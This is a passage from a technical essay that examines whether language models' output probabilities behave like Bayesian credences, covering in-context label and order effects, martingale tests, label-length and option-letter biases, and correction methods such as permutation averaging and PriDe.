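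The exact size depends on the prior. If a is the number of imaginary earlier examples of each label, the formula becomes (k + a)/(n + 2a). A reader who expects collections of reviews to be roughly balanced might have a = 10, and three positives in four would then raise the probability only to 0.54. As a approaches zero, the probability approaches 3/4. Priors of this kind can therefore explain any shift towards the majority label between 0 and ln 3, or 1.10, but no shift towards the minority label. This makes GPT-3's preference for "negative" after three positives and a negative hard to explain as learning about the base rate, unless the model already leaned heavily towards "negative". Comparing two orders of the same examples settles this because a standing preference for one word affects both orders.

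Whether the labels are evidence depends on how someone chose the examples. If an editor deliberately picked three positive reviews, the count is no evidence about the next one, and the probability should not shift. If the four reviews come from a pile of eight that contains exactly four positives, only one of the remaining four is positive, so the probability should fall to 0.25. Similarly, three "Yes" answers out of four factual questions are weak evidence about the next answer if all the questions come from one quiz, but no evidence if the researcher balanced the quiz and picked the examples by their answers.

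These considerations suggest three tests. The table compares two kinds of rational learner with a model that tends to copy recent labels.

| Change to the prompt | Fixed base rate | Drifting base rate | Copying habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| More examples, still three-quarters positive | Shift grows from 0.69 towards 1.10 | Shift levels off as early examples lose weight | Need not depend on the number |
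| Same examples in a new order | No change | Later labels count for more | Later labels count for more |
| A statement that an editor chose the labels | Shift disappears | Shift disappears | Shift remains |

### When order can be evidence

A sequence is *exchangeable* if every reordering of it has the same probability. With a uniform prior on the base rate, the probability of three positives followed by a negative is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 1/5 = 1/20. If the negative comes first, the probability is 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 × 3/5, which is also 1/20. Bruno de Finetti connected exchangeability to Bayesian learning by proving that an infinite sequence is exchangeable exactly when it can be described as independent draws from a distribution with an unknown parameter and a prior on that parameter.

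De Finetti's theorem can apply to the examples without applying to the model. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) assumes that the process generating the data is exchangeable, but explicitly does not assume this of the neural network. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) notes that the theorem describes a language model only if the model's own predictions are exchangeable. Even an ideal Bayesian may use order in some cases. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) shows that the best predictor ignores order when the examples are independent and come from a single task, but notes that order can be informative when the source of the examples changes over time or when earlier results determine which examples come next.

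A drifting base rate would make recent labels more informative. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, fitted a simple version of this idea to eight open models. The models read a sequence of coin flips, and after each flip the researchers recorded the probability of heads. In the formula, α and β are running totals for heads and tails, and every new flip first shrinks both totals by a factor γ:

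α ← γα + 1 if heads, β ← γβ + 1 if tails

After each flip, α and β are both multiplied by γ, and then 1 is added to α for heads or to β for tails. The predicted probability of heads is α/(α + β). With γ = 1 this is the Beta-binomial benchmark, and with a smaller γ older flips count for less. The best-fitting γ was 0.88 for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and 0.47 for its instruction-tuned version, which Meta trained further to follow requests.

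The effect of γ can be seen in an example with three positive film reviews and one negative, where both totals start at 1. If γ is 0.88, the probability that the next review is positive is 0.65 when the negative review comes last and 0.72 when it comes first. If γ is 0.47, the probabilities are 0.44 and 0.92. A final negative review outweighs the three positive ones when γ is below about 0.54, as it was for four of the eight models. The same formula could therefore produce a recency effect as strong as the one in GPT-3.

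However, Gupta and colleagues took the first 50 flips from a coin that landed heads 75% of the time and the next 50 from one that landed heads 25% of the time. A rational learner that suspected a change would also discount the earlier flips. To show that discounting is a bias, researchers would have to find it when the prompt rules out a change, for instance by stating that the examples were shuffled.

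A recency effect is acceptable if the prompt changes the model's credence and the model treats the base rate as drifting. It is a systematic bias if the model has a single credence and its scores reflect that credence plus error. The scores alone fit both readings. One way to distinguish them is to tell the model that the examples were shuffled and check whether the effect shrinks, as it should under the first reading.

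### Adding more examples

In 2021, Sang Michael Xie and colleagues proposed that a language model learns from demonstrations by Bayesian inference about a hidden task. Each example makes some tasks more probable and others less so, and the model predicts what should come next under the probable ones. In such accounts, evidence adds up in log-odds. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) uses this sum to predict how many examples a model needs before it switches from one behaviour to another. The sum also includes the effect of steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the model's internal activations. Predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.97. This is good evidence that examples have roughly additive effects on log-odds, but a non-Bayesian system could also add up its inputs.

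Coins allow a stricter test because the correct probability after every flip is known. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed 100 flips to seven instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They asked for the next flip as a multiple-choice question and used permutation averaging to remove position bias. The standard was again (heads + 1)/(flips + 2).

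The probabilities usually moved in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Smaller models often gave probabilities too close to 0.5. Larger models distinguished the coins better but often gave probabilities too close to 0 or 1. Smaller models also gave visibly different probabilities depending on whether the flips arrived one per message or all in a single prompt. These results support the idea that the models have a state that responds to the evidence. They also suggest that the prompt format affects how strongly that state responds, and a constant offset cannot represent this effect.

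Models behave more extremely on film reviews and other classification tasks. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) gave six models without instruction tuning, from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families, eight labelled descriptions of animals and then described a dog. With four "cat" and four "dog" labels, the models preferred "dog" to "cat" in 51% to 86% of cases. When all eight labels were "cat", they did so in at most 12%. In Qwen3-8B, the share dropped from 42% with seven "cat" labels to 0% with eight.

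A Bayesian learner could also show a sudden drop like this one, which Liu argues does not look like smooth updating. Suppose the learner assigns a 10% prior probability to tasks in which every label is the same, split equally between "cat" and "dog", and otherwise has a uniform prior on the base rate. Seven "cat" labels and one "dog" label rule out the constant tasks and leave odds of 1 to 4 for "dog", while eight "cat" labels leave odds of 1 to 14. Measuring the share of predictions exaggerates this step further, because the prediction changes for every description whose evidence lies between the two thresholds.

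The probabilities Liu reports for one model, Pythia-1B, are closer to the benchmark than the shares suggest. The mean probability of "dog" was 0.443 with balanced labels and 0.048 with eight "cat" labels, so the odds of "dog" against everything else fell by a factor of about 16. The uniform prior predicts a factor of 9, and the prior with constant tasks predicts a factor of 14. The comparison is rough because it uses averages and other words also receive some probability. Pythia-1B was also a poor classifier, with 56% accuracy on balanced labels. Qwen3-8B had 86%, so its fall to 0% is harder to attribute to weak evidence in the descriptions.

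In a further experiment, Liu replaced the labels with five nonsense words, such as "foo" and "vex". Four models gave these words 42% to 67% of the probability for the next label and gave "dog" less than 0.2%. Liu considers this inconsistent with Xie and colleagues' account because varied nonsense should carry no information. But a person who saw "vex" and "foo" beside descriptions of animals would also expect a nonsense word next, while believing that the last animal was a dog. The result is stronger evidence against treating a label's probability as a credence. After demonstrations, that probability measures how likely the label is to come next, and it measures confidence in the claim only if the labels keep their ordinary meaning.

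Even one example can distort the predictions. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) tested models on natural language inference, which means judging whether one sentence follows from another. On a dataset with three possible labels, a single example should raise the probability of its label from 1/3 to 1/2 under a uniform prior. Llama 3.2 and Google's Gemma 2 predicted labels in proportions closer to the true ones with no example than with any single example. Microsoft's Phi-4 predicted the same label for every question when given one example. These results are again shares of predictions, so they show that an effect remains in recent models but not that it exceeds the benchmark.

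When a prompt contains equal numbers of examples for each label, a model has no reason to update its estimate of the base rate. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) still found label biases with strictly balanced examples, which learning from the label counts cannot explain. The paper studied models that generate text by filling in gaps rather than writing from left to right, and traced the biases to the label words themselves.

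### Telling the model about the labels

The clearest way to test whether a model treats example labels as evidence is to keep the labels the same but change what they imply about how common each label is. For example, a prompt could show three positive reviews and one negative, with a note that an editor picked them by label and that half of all the reviews are positive. The note should remove the model's shift toward the majority label if the model had treated the count as evidence, but not if it was merely continuing the pattern.

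In a related experiment, Gupta and colleagues stated a coin's bias directly, in sentences such as "When I flip coins, they land on heads 20% of the time." The statement had little effect on models without instruction tuning, which gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80% whatever the stated figure. Instruction-tuned models came closer to the stated value, especially when it was 0% or 100%. Example flips worked better than statements, and as few as three improved the predictions significantly, although even 100 did not fully reproduce the bias.

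For the models without instruction tuning, this result favours *no credence*. If their probability of heads expressed a belief about the coin, an explicit statement about the coin should have affected it at least as much as three flips. The result also fits the argument by Hofweber and colleagues that pretraining alone may not produce beliefs. The evidence is weaker for the instruction-tuned models, which did respond to the statement. A model could also understand a statement about a coin but not one about how someone chose the examples.

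### Reordering in newer models

Newer models often show smaller order effects than GPT-3. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B on 1,200 questions from the MMLU exam benchmark, with eight demonstrations before each question in 16 random orders. The standard deviation of the correct answer's probability across orders averaged only 0.016. When the researchers averaged the model's probabilities over the orders, it got 359 questions wrong, and it got 319 of those wrong in every order. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), reordering twelve demonstrations did not change the average margin between labels.

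A model can be sensitive to order even when the average effect of order is zero. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* reports that disabling 24 of a model's attention heads, which pass information between tokens, made it prefer whichever label came last. The intact model was neutral because some components counteracted a recency preference in others. A prompt that affects the two sets of components differently might bring the preference back.

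Chlon and colleagues accept that order effects rule out exact Bayesian prediction for exchangeable examples. Their claim is that the effects cost little in predictive accuracy. They measure the cost by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to what actually comes next. The average extra loss over different orders has two parts:

average loss in one order = loss of the order-averaged prediction + cost of order

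For example, suppose the benchmark probability is 2/3 and the model gives 0.85 in one order and 0.45 in the other. The average prediction is 0.65, and its expected log loss is less than 0.001 bits above the benchmark's. With a single order, the excess loss averages 0.144 bits, nearly all of it because of order. The model is then Bayesian when its predictions are averaged over the two orders, but not in either order alone.

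In the main tests, Qwen2.5 models read sequences of random digits. With four zeros and ones in the prompt, the 7-billion-parameter model's predictions, averaged over digit orders, differed from the Bayesian reference by 0.011 bits, the size of the gap between probabilities of 0.70 and 0.76. They were much closer to that reference than to the raw frequency of each digit. After 256 digits, the extra loss for a single order was 0.020 bits.

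Even when the loss is small, predictions can vary enough between example orders to matter for confidence. Chlon and colleagues prove a limit on this variation for a given loss. At a loss of 0.020 bits, the limit is a root-mean-square difference of 0.17 in probability between two random orders. A difference of that size would barely affect a forecaster's score over many digits, but it could move the probability of a claim from 0.45 to 0.62.

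Averaging over orders can also make a model look Bayesian when it uses only the last label. Suppose a model gives the last of four labels a probability of 5/6 and ignores the others. With three positives and one negative, a positive comes last in three-quarters of the orders, so the average probability of "positive" is 3/4 × 5/6 + 1/4 × 1/6 = 2/3. This equals the benchmark, and the average also equals the benchmark for every other mix of four labels. The two would differ in longer prompts, where the benchmark moves closer to the observed proportion. Such a model would also vary between orders far more than Qwen2.5-7B did, so this rule is not a plausible account of Qwen2.5-7B. The example still shows why researchers should report the variation between orders along with the average.

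Averaging over example orders cancels recency bias only when the prompt contains equal numbers of each label. If the last label shifts the log-odds by r in its own direction, averaging over all orders of three positives and one negative leaves a shift of r/2 towards "positive", which looks like majority-label bias.

Order effects may grow with the length of the prompt. *Predictable Compression Failures* (2025) proves that the spread of predictions across orders depends on how quickly the effect of swapping two adjacent items declines with their rank. The spread can grow with the logarithm of the number of items if the effect is inversely proportional to rank, but it stays bounded if the effect declines faster. Chlon and colleagues found logarithmic growth when they reordered 3 to 60 passages of evidence for factual questions, and the increase was steeper in Qwen2.5-7B than in Llama-3.1-8B.

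Random changes across orders and a predictable preference for the last label are both compatible with *one credence plus error*. Neither is a rational change of credence when the prompt makes clear that the order is arbitrary. Chlon and colleagues also ran a control task in which the first demonstration had a special meaning, and removing information about each demonstration's position raised the log loss from 0.12 to 0.66. The model had therefore been using order when it was informative, so not every order effect is a bias.

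### Testing a model against its own predictions

A Bayesian learner with exchangeable data should not expect its credence to move in a particular direction, which is known as the *martingale property*. For example, after three positives and one negative, the benchmark gives 2/3 for "positive". Another positive label would raise this probability to 5/7, and a negative one would lower it to 4/7. The average of these, weighted by the probability of each label, is 2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7 = 2/3, the same as before the new label.

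Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested this question by letting models continue a sequence. They motivate the test with a drug trial in which results are available for 50 of 100 patients and a language model generates the rest. The generated outcomes carry no new information about the drug, so on average they should not change the model's predictions. If they do, the model's forecast for a patient depends on whether it fills in that patient's result first or last.

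In the simplest experiment, models including Llama-2, Mistral and several versions of GPT were given 50 coin flips and generated more. The tests were whether the average stayed the same from early to late flips and whether later changes depended on earlier flips. Most models passed when they generated 25 flips, with GPT-4 the main exception, but more failed at 100. All the models except GPT-3.5 deviated clearly on draws from a normal distribution. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also deviated on short descriptions of patients with a symptom and a disease. Falck and colleagues conclude that learning from demonstrations is not Bayesian for exchangeable data.

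Failures on long sequences are weaker evidence than failures on short ones because, as Falck and colleagues note, a small chance of error at each step accumulates. A 1% chance of error per step gives a 22% chance of at least one error over 25 steps and a 63% chance over 100. They therefore concentrated on short sequences and large deviations. The models they tested were from 2024 or earlier, and the tests used simple artificial data.

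A model can also pass the martingale test while still being sensitive to order. Gupta and colleagues' discounting formula has the martingale property for any γ. With γ = 0.47 and the negative review last, the probability of "positive" is 0.44. It rises to 0.74 after another positive review and falls to 0.21 after another negative one, and the average weighted by the probability of each review is again 0.44. But the same formula gives 0.92 if the negative review came first, so researchers need to test reordering separately. This kind of discounting cannot explain a martingale failure, though the failure could still be rational for a learner that expects some other pattern, such as a base rate that tends to return to 0.5.

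A martingale failure on shuffled or independent data means that the model's confidence drifts as it reads its own output, without any new information about the world. This resembles Smolin and Wilder's finding that about half of the variation in a model's probability reports depended on the reasoning it had just written. Both results are evidence against a credence that stays fixed throughout a long answer. They leave open whether a model has a single credence when it reads a prompt, because a state that changes over a hundred generated tokens may still determine the answer to the next question.

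## Measuring preferences for answer words, option letters and positions

A model can favour an answer before it has seen any demonstrations. To measure common-token bias, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-3 sort DBPedia entries, split equally among 14 topics, without demonstrations. GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Across the 14 labels, the prediction rate had a correlation of 0.67 with the label word's frequency in Google's Ngram counts.

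As with majority-label bias, a ratio of predictions doesn't give the size of the offset in log-odds. Choosing common answers may also be reasonable when a model has to guess, and GPT-3 had no information that the dataset was balanced.

For contextual calibration, Zhao and colleagues estimated the model's preference between labels with inputs such as "N/A". After two sample film reviews, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive. The method divides each label's probability by its probability for "N/A". This subtracts ln(0.618/0.382), or 0.48, from the log-odds of "positive", so a review's probability of being positive falls from 0.70 to 0.59. The correction sets the zero point for preference by assuming that an unbiased model would split "N/A" evenly between the labels.

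Common-token bias has a counterpart in multiple-choice tests. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) scored options by their popularity on Wikipedia and found that 22 models tended to choose popular options over less popular correct ones.

### Labels of different lengths

Many labels consist of several tokens. A label's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it, so every extra token lowers it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025), in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, found that this led an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to predict short topic labels such as "Health" and "Sports" far too often.

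Suppose a model gives "Sports" a probability of 0.20 and "Business" 0.15. After "Business" it gives "&" 0.80, and after "Business &" it gives "Finance" 0.95. The label "Business & Finance" then has a probability of 0.15 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.114, which is lower than that of "Sports". The usual remedy is to take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, here the cube root of 0.114, which is 0.48. "Business & Finance" now scores higher than "Sports", which stays at 0.20, but only because its last two tokens are predictable from the ones before them.

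Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense correct for this by dividing each label's geometric mean by the value the same label receives for inputs without content. If those inputs give "Sports" 0.10 and "Business" 0.10, and the later tokens have the same probabilities as before, the baselines are 0.10 and 0.42. The ratios are then 2.0 for "Sports" and 1.14 for "Business & Finance", so "Sports" again has the higher score. On eight datasets, the correction raised the Llama model's average macro-F1 score from 54.7 with the geometric mean alone to 63.5. Macro-F1 is a measure of accuracy that weights all labels equally. On two datasets with only four or five labels, the corrected scores did worse than the uncorrected probabilities.

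The corrected ratios are still not comparable between labels of different lengths. In the example, the text raised the probability of "Business" by a factor of 1.5, but the cube root reduced that factor to 1.14. A one-token label would have kept the full 1.5. Even when the correction improves the choice of label, it can be a poor basis for a confidence score.

The low probability of a long label, calculated as the product of its token probabilities, is correct for that exact string. It becomes a bias when a researcher reads it as confidence in the topic, which the model could also have named "Finance" or "Economics". This problem led Keeling and Street to add up the probabilities of equivalent answers.

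### Moving the correct answer

Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem of length, because the model answers with a single letter, but the letters introduce their own biases. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) measured these biases in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, using 20 models from the Llama, Vicuna, Falcon and GPT-3.5 families. They tested the models on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA (everyday questions with five options). For the open models, they took the letter with the highest probability as the answer.

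Their simplest test moved every correct answer on MMLU to the same letter. The table shows accuracy in percent for four of the models.

| Model | Original order | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama-30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| falcon-inst-40B | 51.5 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 |
| llama-2-70B | 64.0 | 61.5 | 68.6 | 64.1 | 62.0 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 |

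Every column used the same questions and options. llama-30B trailed gpt-3.5-turbo by 14 points in the original order but led by 3 when every correct answer was at A. llama-30B's average score over the four letters was 53.4%, almost the same as its original score, so a benchmark with evenly spread answers largely hides a model's preference for particular letters. On 1,000 questions with 250 correct answers at each letter, llama-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%.

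Zheng and colleagues summarise the preference in one number, the standard deviation of the model's *recall* across option letters. The recall of a letter is the share of questions the model answers correctly when that letter is the right answer. On MMLU, the standard deviation was 8.5 percentage points for llama-30B and 5.5 for gpt-3.5-turbo.

Models in the same family did not consistently favour the same letter, even Llama models trained on the same data. Within a single model, the favourite letter was moderately stable across subjects. Adding demonstrations to the prompt could change it. With none, llama-30B avoided C, but with five it favoured C.

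### Letter or place in the list?

In an ordinary list, A is always at the top, so a preference for the letter looks exactly like a preference for the first place. For a question with two options, let λ be the preference for A and ρ the preference for the first place, both in log-odds. Fincher's score is then

s = θ ± λ ± ρ

with a plus before λ if he has the letter A and a plus before ρ if he comes first. Swapping the names in an ordinary list changes both signs together and reveals only the sum λ + ρ. To separate the two, a researcher has to print some lists with B above A. If Fincher in first place scores 2.1 with the letter A and 1.1 with the letter B, λ is 0.5.

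Zheng and colleagues ran two experiments of this kind. In the first, they shuffled the letters, so that B might label the first option. This should have spread the effect of any position preference evenly across the letters, but the standard deviation of gpt-3.5-turbo's recalls on MMLU barely changed, from 5.5 to 5.1. In the second, they removed the letters and had the model write out its chosen option, and the standard deviation fell to 1.0. Across the 20 models, removing the letters reduced the average standard deviation from 12.4 to 6.0. They concluded that the main cause is a preference for the letter tokens, and that position preferences are weaker and less regular.

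Removing the letters also changed how they obtained answers from the open models. Instead of comparing the probabilities of the letters, they compared the probabilities of the option texts, adjusted for length. The biases from word frequency and label length described above can affect this comparison. Average accuracy fell by 2.1 points on MMLU and 7.0 on CommonsenseQA. Part of the change in the recalls may therefore come from the new scoring method.

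Several models did not fit the general conclusion. Removing the letters only reduced llama-30B's imbalance from 8.5 to 7.0, and llama-2-13B's rose from 7.5 to 9.6. The rise could mean that the model's preferences for letters and positions had partly cancelled each other out. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found something similar when language models wrote the questions themselves. With letters, Llama models tended to put the correct answer at A, while Qwen3 and DeepSeek models tended to put it at B. Without letters, the models shifted towards the first position.

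*GYROval* (2026) describes the size of option bias as well established but its cause as disputed. The direction of the bias varies considerably. In four-option tests, *SCOPE* (2025) found that ChatGPT and Llama models most often chose the first option, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred the last.

Someone who only wants a corrected confidence score may not need to settle the dispute. If every prompt uses A to D in the usual order, each letter always appears in the same position, so a correction can remove the combined effect of letter and position preferences.

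### Averaging over orders

The most direct correction is permutation averaging, which combines an option's scores from different orderings of the options. Suppose a model's credence favors Fincher over Tarantino by 4 to 1, and its preference for A doubles the odds of whichever name is option A. Fincher's odds are then 8 to 1 when he is option A, for a score of 0.889, and 2 to 1 when he is option B, for a score of 0.667.

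The average of the two probabilities is 0.778, which is too low. The average of the two log-odds, 2.08 and 0.69, is 1.39, which converts back to exactly 0.8. A stronger bias widens the gap. With a tenfold preference for A, the scores are 0.976 and 0.286, which average to 0.631, while averaging the log-odds still gives a probability of 0.8. With more than two options, the equivalent method averages the logarithms of each option's probabilities, exponentiates the averages, and rescales the results to sum to 1.

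Zheng and colleagues averaged probabilities in their version and found that the combined distributions were noticeably flatter than the originals. They suggest that pooling different orders makes answers more moderate, as pooling experts does. The arithmetic above would also flatten the distributions, even if the model's belief never changed.

Using every order takes 24 prompts for a question with four options and 120 for one with five. Cyclic permutation uses only the rotations of the list (ABCD, DABC, CDAB, BCDA), so a question with four options needs four prompts. Each option appears once at every letter, which is enough to cancel any fixed preference for letters or positions. However, rotation leaves most options next to the same neighbours. If a model's score for an option depends partly on how it compares with the one above, rotations will not cancel that effect. A model may therefore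 give the same answer in every rotation but a different one when the list is reversed.

A method that takes less computation uses only one order of the options and its reverse. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) shows that this can leave some letter preferences in place. Reversing four options swaps A with D and B with C, so each option receives the average preference for its two letters. If a model's preferences for A, B, C and D are +0.6, +0.2, −0.2 and −0.6 on the log scale, each pair cancels exactly. If they are +0.4, −0.4, −0.4 and +0.4, neither pair cancels. When Ok and colleagues added artificial preferences of each kind to models' outputs, the method removed the first kind and left the second. The models' own preferences were a mixture of the two, and on average about half of their size remained.

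### PriDe

Zheng and colleagues designed PriDe, short for "debiasing with prior estimation", to avoid permuting every question. It starts from the assumption that the probability of a letter is a product:

P(letter i) = prior(i) × belief(option at i) / Z

The prior is the model's preference for letter i, the belief concerns the option printed beside that letter, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Multiplying the prior by the belief treats them as independent. Zheng and colleagues also assume that reordering the options changes neither the belief in each option nor the prior for each letter, though the prior may depend on the question.

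Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln P(letter i) = ln prior(i) + ln belief(option at i) − ln Z

Averaging this over all rotations of a question makes the belief term the same for every letter, because each option appears under each letter once. The Z term changes between orders, but in any one order it is the same for all letters. The letters' averages therefore differ only because of the prior. Exponentiating the averages and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives the prior.

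In the Fincher example, A receives a probability of 0.889 in one order and 0.333 in the other, and the geometric mean is 0.544. B receives 0.111 and 0.667, and the geometric mean is 0.272. The ratio of the means is 2 to 1, so the prior is 0.667 for A and 0.333 for B. This recovers the twofold preference for A without using the correct answer.

PriDe calculates this prior for a small sample of questions, typically 5%, and averages the results. For every other question, it prompts the model once and divides each letter's probability by the average prior. If the model gives A a probability of 0.70 on a new question, the odds fall from 2.33 to 1.17 and the corrected score is 0.54. With four options, PriDe needs an average of 1.15 prompts per question, compared with 4 for cyclic permutation.

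On MMLU, PriDe cut the standard deviation of llama-30B's recalls from 8.5 to 3.6, nearly as low as cyclic permutation did (3.2). It raised accuracy only from 53.1% to 54.0%, while cyclic permutation raised it to 57.2%. A prior estimated in one subject also worked reasonably well in others. But for llama-2-70B, which started with little imbalance, PriDe raised the standard deviation from 4.1 to 5.7.

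Using one average prior for all questions assumes that the preference is a constant offset, an assumption the derivation does not need. A separate test is needed to determine whether the preference varies with the content of the question.

### Is the remainder a "true belief"?

Zheng and colleagues describe the second term of their equation as the model's "true belief about the option content". This overstates what their method, PriDe, can establish, because they assume from the start that the belief does not depend on option order.

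With two options, the assumption cannot be tested. Two orders yield two log-odds, and the equation has two unknowns, the prior and the belief, so every possible pair of scores has an exact solution. Even a model that answered at random would be assigned a "true belief". With four options, the four rotations yield twelve independent log-ratios, while the prior and the belief have three unknowns each, which leaves six degrees of freedom for testing the assumptions. If no prior and belief reproduce all twelve log-ratios to within the noise, at least one of the assumptions is wrong.

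Even if the equation fits perfectly, the remainder contains everything about an option that moves with it when the options are reordered. Any preference for common words or popular names would be part of the "belief", as would any clue in the options' wording. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) gave three models the options of 400 legal questions without the questions, placing the correct option at each of the four letters in turn. Averaging over the placements changed the models' success rates by at most 0.022 from those in the printed order. Permutation therefore does not stop a model from recognising correct options without the question. A student who picks the most carefully worded option may really believe it is right, but that belief comes from knowing how examiners write rather than from knowing the law.

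The remainder also covers only the listed options. Even if a model had low credence in all four directors on a list, their corrected probabilities would still sum to 1. At best, these probabilities are credences conditional on one of the options being correct.

### When the corrected answer still depends on order

If PriDe's assumptions and prior were exactly right for every question, the corrected answer would be the same in every order of the options, except for ties. Ok and colleagues checked this with 41 open models and 12 benchmarks, asking every question once in each rotation.

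They use two measures. The *flip rate* is the share of questions for which the model's chosen option changes between rotations. The *positional skew* is the standard deviation, across letters, of the shares of answers each letter receives on those questions. A question whose answer never changes contributes one choice to every letter, so only flipping questions can make the totals uneven. It follows that

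unevenness of all answers = flip rate × positional skew

A single bias score, the flip rate multiplied by the skew, can be the same for an unstable model with a mild preference and a stable model with a strong one. For example, if 20% of questions flip in one model, and 40% of its answers to those questions are A and 20% are each other letter, the skew is 0.087. If only 5% of questions flip in another model, but 85% of its answers to those questions are A and 5% are each other letter, the skew is 0.346. The product is 0.017 in both cases.

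In one of their examples of a flip, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini was asked which type of energy a radiator gives off. It answered A in all four orders, although A stood in turn for heat, electrical, solar and light. When "heat" was at B, C or D, it still received 0.44, 0.44 and 0.32 of the probability, respectively. Each wrong option received a high probability only at A, so averaging the probabilities over the four orders selects "heat".

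The table compares corrections on questions with at least three options. The accuracy gap is the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between placing all correct answers at the best letter and placing them all at the worst. The last column gives the change in the share of questions on which the model chooses the same wrong option in every rotation.

| Correction | Questions that flip | Accuracy gap | Change in accuracy | Change in consistently wrong |
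|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 16.7 | – | – |
| PriDe | Almost as many | 9.6 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| One order and its reverse | About a third fewer | 8.2 | +2.8 | +6.2 |
| PriDe, then both orders | About a third fewer | 5.3 | +2.9 | +6.6 |

PriDe nearly halved the accuracy gap but did not change the flip rate. It spread the changing answers more evenly across the letters without making the model choose the same option more consistently. An evaluator who looked only at the accuracy gap would rate PriDe about as highly as averaging over two option orders.

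The remaining flips show that one fixed letter preference plus one fixed belief per question does not fully describe these models. Ok and colleagues do not separate the possible reasons, which include errors in the estimated prior and preferences that depend on the question. The flips are weaker evidence against a stable belief than their number might suggest, because they are concentrated in questions where the two leading options had similar probabilities, so a small disturbance is enough to change the answer. A randomly chosen flipping question has a narrower gap between those options than a randomly chosen stable question about 85% of the time.

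The last column shows why stability should not be treated as a sign of success. Averaging an order with its reverse made more questions consistently wrong than it made answers right. In about nine of ten of these newly stable cases, the model settled on the option it had already chosen most often. This is a problem for someone who wants correct answers, but not for someone trying to find out what the model believes, since a false belief should also survive reordering.

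### Option bias in current models

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the answer-moving test on MMLU with newer models. The table gives the accuracy gap between the best and worst letter, in percentage points. The models' extended reasoning modes were off throughout, but in the last two columns the prompt asked the model to reason step by step before answering.

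| Model | Direct answer | Direct, five examples | Reasoning | Reasoning, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Gaps of 7 or 8 points still occur in very large models when they answer directly, the setting in which researchers usually read token probabilities. Step-by-step reasoning narrowed most of the gaps, whereas Zheng and colleagues found that it helped gpt-3.5-turbo only slightly, lowering the standard deviation of recalls from 5.5 to 4.5. But GPT-5.2 had its largest English gap when it reasoned and saw five examples.

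The gaps were often wider in languages other than English. With step-by-step reasoning and no examples, GPT-5.2's gap was 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese, and Qwen3-32B's was 2.9 in English and 29.5 in Arabic. Chance alone would produce some gap between the best and worst of four results. With 1,425 questions per language, gaps of a point or two therefore mean little, but gaps of 20 points are far too large to be chance.

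Li and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4 in their "thinking" modes, in which a model writes out long reasoning before it answers. Accuracy was almost the same whichever letter marked the correct answer, and they call such models nearly immune to position bias. Two models from one company are narrow evidence for that claim. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) reports that reordering options and moving the correct answer changed reasoning models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, mostly by more than 5 percentage points. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so 5 points is about ten questions, and some of the change may be noise.

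A small or non-significant gap does not prove that a bias is absent. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) uses a more suitable method for its tests on a law school entrance exam. It tests for a difference between original and shuffled orders, and also runs an equivalence test, which checks whether the data can rule out a difference of more than two percentage points.

A model can also use its reasoning to choose an answer by its letter. In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) tested 13 open models, several of them reasoning models, on four-option questions in which both the questions and the options were made of random words. When the correct answer had the same letter in the test questions and in five demonstrations, some models scored above 95%, compared with 25% by chance. OpenAI's GPT-OSS referred openly to the answers in the demonstrations when reasoning about the new question.

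A preference for A after five demonstrations with the answer A is hard to call a bias. The Beta-binomial benchmark, extended to four letters, then gives A a probability of (5 + 1)/(5 + 4), or 0.67, so choosing A every time is the best strategy. This preference belongs with the effects of demonstration labels, and five examples with the same letter can make a test of letter preference meaningless.

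Accuracy gaps are also a poor measure of how far confidence moves. Reading the letter's probability after a long chain of reasoning does not solve this, because the reasoning has usually stated the answer already and the letter repeats it. To measure the preference in a reasoning model, a researcher would have to run the reasoning many times with the options in each order and compare how often it ends at each option.

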